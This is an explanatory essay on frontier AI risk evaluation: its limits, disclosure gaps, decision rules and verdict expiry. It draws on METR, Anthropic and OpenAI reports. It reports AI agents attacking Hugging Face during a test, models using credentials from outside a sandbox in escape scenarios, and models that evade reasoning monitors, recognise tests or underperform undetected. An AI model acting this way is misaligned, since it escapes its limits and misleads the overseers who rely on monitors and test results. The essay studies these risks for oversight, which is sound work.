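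A clean result also provides no direct evidence about dangers that nobody tested for. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, did not cover misuse or most kinds of sabotage. Sometimes the test itself creates the danger, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A score for hacking skill would not have measured the risk that the agents would escape from the test.

Testers can't try every combination of tools either. Ten optional tools make 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), and testing each one 299 times would take 306,176 trials. Testers can give the model all ten tools at once, but it might choose badly among so many. New tools will also appear after release, and people will connect agents in ways the testers didn't think of. The agents in the Hugging Face attack made such a connection themselves when they began to exchange messages.

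Short tests also limit what a failure proves. A hundred attempts of one hour each are not equivalent to one attempt of a hundred hours, because the model starts afresh each time and can't build on what it learned. Testers may have only days or weeks with a model (SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5), while users have months to find better methods. Extra computing power lets testers run more trials in that time, but they still need time to study the failures and think of new methods.

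Trials also cannot confirm what testers took on trust. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that such an assurance is true, and the test result would be worthless if it were false. Even after a million clean trials, the reviewer would still see a 10% chance that the result is worthless.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit on ability

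Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from such problems that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better software, further training or a new way of using it. Testers have no principled way to know that they have found the best method. Barnett and Thiergart wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. They consider this a limit of any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour.

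In the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software weakness (buffer overflows). Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. More trials of the original setup would not have revealed this ability. With 50 successes in 1,000 independent trials, testers would have calculated an upper bound on the success rate of a little over 6%.

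Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about models that act on their own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They may be better than amateurs if they have a version without safeguards, can train it further, and the developer keeps the weights secure. They may not be better than a state with many experts and a large budget, and the state's abilities are secret. A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. Fine-tuning might also miss these abilities, for example if the model could find a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

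They also doubt that testers will get a warning. Company frameworks often assume that models will develop simpler, related abilities before the dangerous ones. But a model may gain the dangerous abilities so soon after the simpler ones that no test falls in between, or it may gain both at once. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks while working on it.

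*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound, but considers how to make that estimate most useful. It recommends that testers split their effort between tests close to what current models can do and tests for much more severe abilities. Testers who worked only on the first kind could track steady progress but might miss a sudden jump.

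Defenders of inability arguments can reply that a developer needs only good reason to think the model is far from dangerous, not a proven upper bound, and that a failed test is not the only evidence for this. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even though nobody can strictly rule out that some future scaffolding would make it dangerous. They conclude that the margin of safety must be large. AISI also considers the inability argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities.

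Trends provide some of this additional evidence. If a model's general scores and the computing power used to train it are in line with those of earlier models, a huge hidden ability would be surprising. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.6 Sol. But a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and the jump in the Naptime result required no new model.

Real use is also informative, because millions of users try far more methods than any team of testers. If nobody has got dangerous work out of a model after a year, an easy way to do it is less likely to exist. This evidence is available only for models already in use, including older models that resemble the new one, and only if somebody would notice a success. Suppose a developer would detect 1 in 10 successful attacks. If it detected none in 2,995 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1%, the same as for 299 attempts it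 could observe fully. Skilled attackers hide what they do, so the developer may be least likely to detect the successes that matter most.

The worse a model fails a test, the stronger the evidence that it lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing cannot prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but they go too far when they write that evaluations do not provide strong evidence about a lack of capabilities. If a model can't follow a page of instructions, new software is very unlikely to turn it into an expert attacker. If it nearly completes an attack, a modest improvement might be enough. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose fourteenfold with better scaffolding alone, which gives some idea of the margin a developer may need.

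### Results that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can weigh a failed test only if they know that it took place and what the testers did. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific results for 31 of them (3.6%), The Indian Express reported. Nine models (1.1%) had such results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find. According to the firm, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of dangerous abilities across cybersecurity, biology and loss of control.

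The counting method partly explains the low percentages. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that published results for its main model and released nine smaller versions would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count versions differently.

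The count also depends on what the companies publish, and they may have run tests that they kept private. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese research institute, that found high risks in some Chinese models, but CAICT didn't name the models behind most of the results. Outside testers provide some of the missing information. In 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattack tools as an agent.

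SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. Several publish system cards for major models but also leave gaps. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies across the industry still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight, transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*, found that leading developers consistently report results on tests of general ability but not on most safety benchmarks.

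Even a published result may lack the numbers a reader needs to judge it. Kaur proposes that developers report the number of trials and successes for each type of harm, what they counted as one trial, how similar repeated runs were, and the resulting upper bound on the success rate. Developers already have this information when they finish a test. If a harm is too rare for any feasible number of trials to rule out, Kaur proposes that they say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

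## Reaching the verdict and knowing when it expires

A developer deciding on a release often has conflicting evidence. For example, OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Someone still has to reach one verdict for each threshold.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, the people who decide work for the business that wants to release the model, and outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that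 it had not.

### Ruled out, not ruled out and reached

A developer has *ruled out* a dangerous ability if the evidence shows, with a margin for error, that the model falls short of the threshold. The model has *reached* the threshold if the evidence shows that it has the ability. If neither is clear, the developer *cannot rule out* the ability and has to decide how to treat the model until it knows more.

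OpenAI went through two of these stages with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI still paused any work with the model that did not meet its stricter security rules. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI said that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that verdict before acting, its staff would have kept using a Critical model under weaker controls for several weeks.

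The same numbers can support different verdicts, depending on the decision rule. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The model is below the threshold if the rule uses the central estimate, but not if the rule requires the whole interval to be below 2.

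| Rule | Verdict at 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |
|---|---|
| Reached only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not reached |
| Reached if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not reached |
| Ruled out only if the whole interval is below 2 | Cannot rule out |

Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (system card, quoted by Zinner). Mowshowitz objects that a company cannot rule out a doubling when 32 of 100 refits of its own data give a figure of 2 or more. Anthropic could reply that a doubling alone does not meet the threshold, because its policy also requires that AI plausibly account for much of it, though this reply supports a verdict of "not reached" better than one of "ruled out".

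The right rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. If treating a dangerous model as safe is *k* times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one, the developer should add safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*), which is about 5% when *k* is 20. If the 32 refits correspond to a 32% probability, the developer should add safeguards whenever *k* is more than about 2. A developer who waits until danger is more likely than not is therefore treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

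### How wide a margin to keep

The margin below a threshold has to cover errors in the measurement, methods the testers did not try, and progress before the next test. Suppose testers measure a time horizon of 4 hours and allow a factor of 2 for measurement error and a factor of 1.5 for better tools. If the next test is six months away and the horizon of the company's newest models doubles every four months, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2.8 before that test. The product of these numbers is about 34 hours, so the company can rely on the verdict for six months only if a model would need a horizon longer than that to be dangerous.

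If the company tested again after two months, the growth factor would be 1.4 and the total about 17 hours. It can therefore make up for a small margin by testing more often. Multiplying the allowances is pessimistic, because the errors are unlikely to all be large at once, but leaving out an allowance assumes that the error it covers is zero.

Developers rarely publish a margin of this kind. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel biological weapons, but asks what score would have changed the verdict. If a company does not set that score before the test, it can explain away each new result. It can also compare each model only with the one before, find a modest improvement every time, and never notice that the models have passed the threshold.

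### The precautionary cases of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, after an uplift result just short of its threshold. It did not claim that the model had reached the threshold, and it said it might relax the protections if further study showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

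Both companies added safeguards because they could not show that the models were safe, which in effect reversed the burden of proof. They also gained practice running the safeguards before these were clearly necessary.

The drawback of a precautionary verdict is that it can become permanent, because a company that has already added the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial that would show how dangerous the model is. A year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI was still "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity too. It was more definite about AI self-improvement, saying that none of the three reached High.

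### METR's review of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6

Outsiders can seldom examine how a company got from its evidence to its verdict. METR was able to do so in spring 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reconstructs the argument in steps:

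1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

The first step normally rests on tests, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its automated evaluations mostly "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

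One survey question, which METR considered crucial, was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR pointed out that, from these answers alone, the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. If missing the danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example above, the developer needs to know whether the chance is above or below 5%, and could not tell from the survey.

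Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Its risk report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's original review called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%", some after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

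The follow-up could also have biased the result. Anthropic wrote only to people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to give it on a form. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But a fair procedure would also have asked some of the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question.

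METR found further problems with the survey's wording. The title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and the opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, figures that lifearchitect also quotes.

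Even a perfect survey would have supported only the first step. METR thought AI research is probably an early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. Progress could become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. METR was therefore unsure whether showing that a model cannot fully automate research is enough to call the risk low.

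METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's risk report to rely on.

Anthropic could not have used this defence when it released the model in February, because the months of public use came afterwards. METR's agreement in May shows that the verdict was probably right, but not that Anthropic had enough evidence for it at the time. Public use also reveals less about a model's ability to do AI research than about most of its other abilities, since much of the relevant work takes place inside a few companies that do not publish it.

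METR recommended several changes:

- Offer an answer such as "very unlikely (under 1%)", or let staff enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording.
- Track earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover because the argument applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but asked for no redactions. METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published the same year, because the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication.

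### The latest verdicts

OpenAI's newest ratings are for a version of GPT-6.2 dated 23 November 2026 and adapted for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it is Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same ratings six days earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, differs only in self-improvement, where it falls below High.

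The table gives the main verdicts for these models, as well as for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini verdicts come from a November 2025 company report, so they are a year older than the others and a poor guide to later Google models.

| Model | Area | Verdict | Reason or evidence for "not reached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | None needed, since this is the top level |
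| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High, not Critical | Invited experts found it weak at devising new threats, and OpenAI's tests showed little progress |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | OpenAI's listed tests assess High, not Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | Below High | Results on several tests differed substantially from Astra's |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel weapons | Not reached | No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged what was new |
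| Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Not reached by this model, with uncertainty | Best estimate of acceleration below 2; full automation unlikely |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity, second tier | Not reached | Cannot run whole operations alone while developing new attacks and adapting to stay in a network |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not reached | Instructions not new or complete enough to help attackers with low or medium resources significantly |
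| Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Early-warning level reached, critical level not reached | Solved none of a newer, harder set of challenges from start to finish |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Machine learning research | Not reached | Scored below the early-warning level |

Known weapons are missing from the Mythos 5.2 rows because Anthropic had already stopped making the inability argument for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous model, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the same card, Anthropic holds its judgement on novel weapons "with some uncertainty".

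The evidence for that judgement is less reassuring than the judgement itself. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model on two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, which at eight hours a day is 7.5 times as long as the teams had. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 working days.

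Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can replace a rare specialist, not whether it saves time. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations, mistakes that a specialist would be expected to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a similar reason, saying that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. A verdict that depends on a few persistent weaknesses could change quickly if a new model overcame them.

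The cyber verdicts show how much depends on the wording of a threshold. Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, or 39%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on the same benchmark, although the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level, Critical, while Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its second tier. Both verdicts can be correct, because a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, even if it cannot sustain a whole operation. A reader who saw only "Critical" and "not reached" would probably overestimate the difference between the two models.

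The verdict on AI research is the most disputed. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at this work than the released model. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found in a separate investigation that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

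Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after it released Mythos 5.2, because its policy also counts acceleration it expects from future models. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. Either way, a company can no longer conclude that it has nothing to prepare for because its latest model falls short of this threshold.

### What replaces the inability argument

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it has to show that something else prevents the harm. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how the developers test those safeguards.

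To prevent misuse, the developer mainly needs filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who can bypass them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The relevant evidence for Fable is therefore how often attackers get past the safeguards, not what the model could do without them.

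The developer still needs a margin, but now builds it into the filters. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. A wider margin blocks more legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the company removed false alarms without narrowing the margin, but we can't tell that from the number of blocked requests alone.

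A developer addressing harm from the model itself has to argue that the model is unlikely to have harmful goals, or that people would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this argument through eight claims. Several concern the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about and those it may have missed. Others concern whether monitoring, security and review would prevent harm from a misaligned model, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

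The first of the eight is still an inability claim: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. The safeguards depend on it. If a model can hide an attack from its monitors, the monitors provide little protection, and if it can underperform undetected, the tests of its other abilities become unreliable. The replacement argument needs at least these claims about what models and people cannot do:

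- The model cannot reliably deceive or disable the systems that monitor it.
- It cannot escape from the environment in which it works, or copy its own weights out of the company.
- It cannot recognise tests well enough to behave safely only while someone is watching.
- Attackers cannot get past the filters often enough to do serious damage, or steal the weights.

These claims face all the difficulties of the original inability argument, including elicitation, small samples and expiry. The abilities they concern are also growing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert capabilities than its earlier models, but judged them not strong enough to invalidate the argument. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. METR judged in the first half of 2026 that the models of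 the time would find it very hard to disable or fool monitors, and this judgement needs checking against each new model.

Models can behave better in tests while the case that they are incapable of causing a catastrophe gets weaker. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was the more capable model, so it probably could have escaped more often than it did. But it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, as it had in its August 2026 risk report. Before that report, it had rated the risk very low.

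### What ends a verdict's validity

A verdict applies to a particular model, with particular tools, in a particular setting. It can become outdated even if nobody made a mistake in the tests. The main causes are:

- *Further training.* A new round of training can add an ability or remove a refusal. The tests must then cover the new version, or the developer must show that the change could not have affected the result.
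- *New tools.* A model that failed without a web browser or specialised biology software may succeed with them. Users can build such tools after the release without telling the developer.
- *Cheaper computing.* Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $1,000 and succeeds 0.5% of the time. With $10,000, an attacker has about a 5% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $100, the same budget pays for 100 attempts and the chance rises to 39%, although the model is no better.
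- *Published or stolen weights.* The developer loses control over training, tools and monitoring all at once, and can no longer withdraw the model.

Publishing a model's weights calls for a much wider margin, because the verdict has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. As an invented example, suppose new methods double what a fixed model can do every year. A company that will retest in six months and can withdraw its model needs to allow for a factor of 1.4. If people will use published weights for five years, the developer needs to allow for a factor of 32.

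A verdict about one model can also make people complacent about the next, which may be much more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it judged the model very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, which it expected models to cross in the near future. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating the GPT-5.6 models as High, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

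Some developers state which models a verdict covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an argument that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a specified scope. Such a scope saves the developer from repeating every test for a minor update. It has to be defined by limits that someone can check, such as a maximum amount of extra training or a maximum score on a general benchmark, because the developer will be tempted to call a major update minor.

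### When to test again

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when either a model had four times the effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The first trigger accounts for a jump in scale, and the second for slow improvement in how people use a model. A developer should also retest after a model does something that the verdict had ruled out.

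It has become hard to keep up with model releases by reassessing risk at fixed intervals. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. For Mythos 5.2, the company described how the new model changed its existing argument about misalignment, instead of writing a new one. Mowshowitz likes this method because readers can see what is new, but fears that a company will keep relying on an old argument by dismissing each change as small. A developer could limit this danger by periodically making the whole case from scratch, preferably with outside reviewers who had no part in the earlier version.

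The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns several of these ideas into commitments. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories have to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, insufficient elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They also have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, and justify that estimate.

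Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains three things:

1. Why the risks are acceptable, including the size of the safety margins.
2. Under what foreseeable conditions this justification would no longer hold.
3. How the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders contributed.

The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools and greater use of computing power when the model runs. The company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

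The code lets companies choose their own tiers and margins, so a signatory could still adopt lenient ones, but it would have to defend them to a regulator. A company that relied on a survey like Anthropic's, for example, would have to explain what margin an answer of "under 50%" leaves.

A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can also prepare before training it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could first improve its alignment standards and the protection of its model weights. Amodei described the delay as precautionary, not a response to any incident, and said the company might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.
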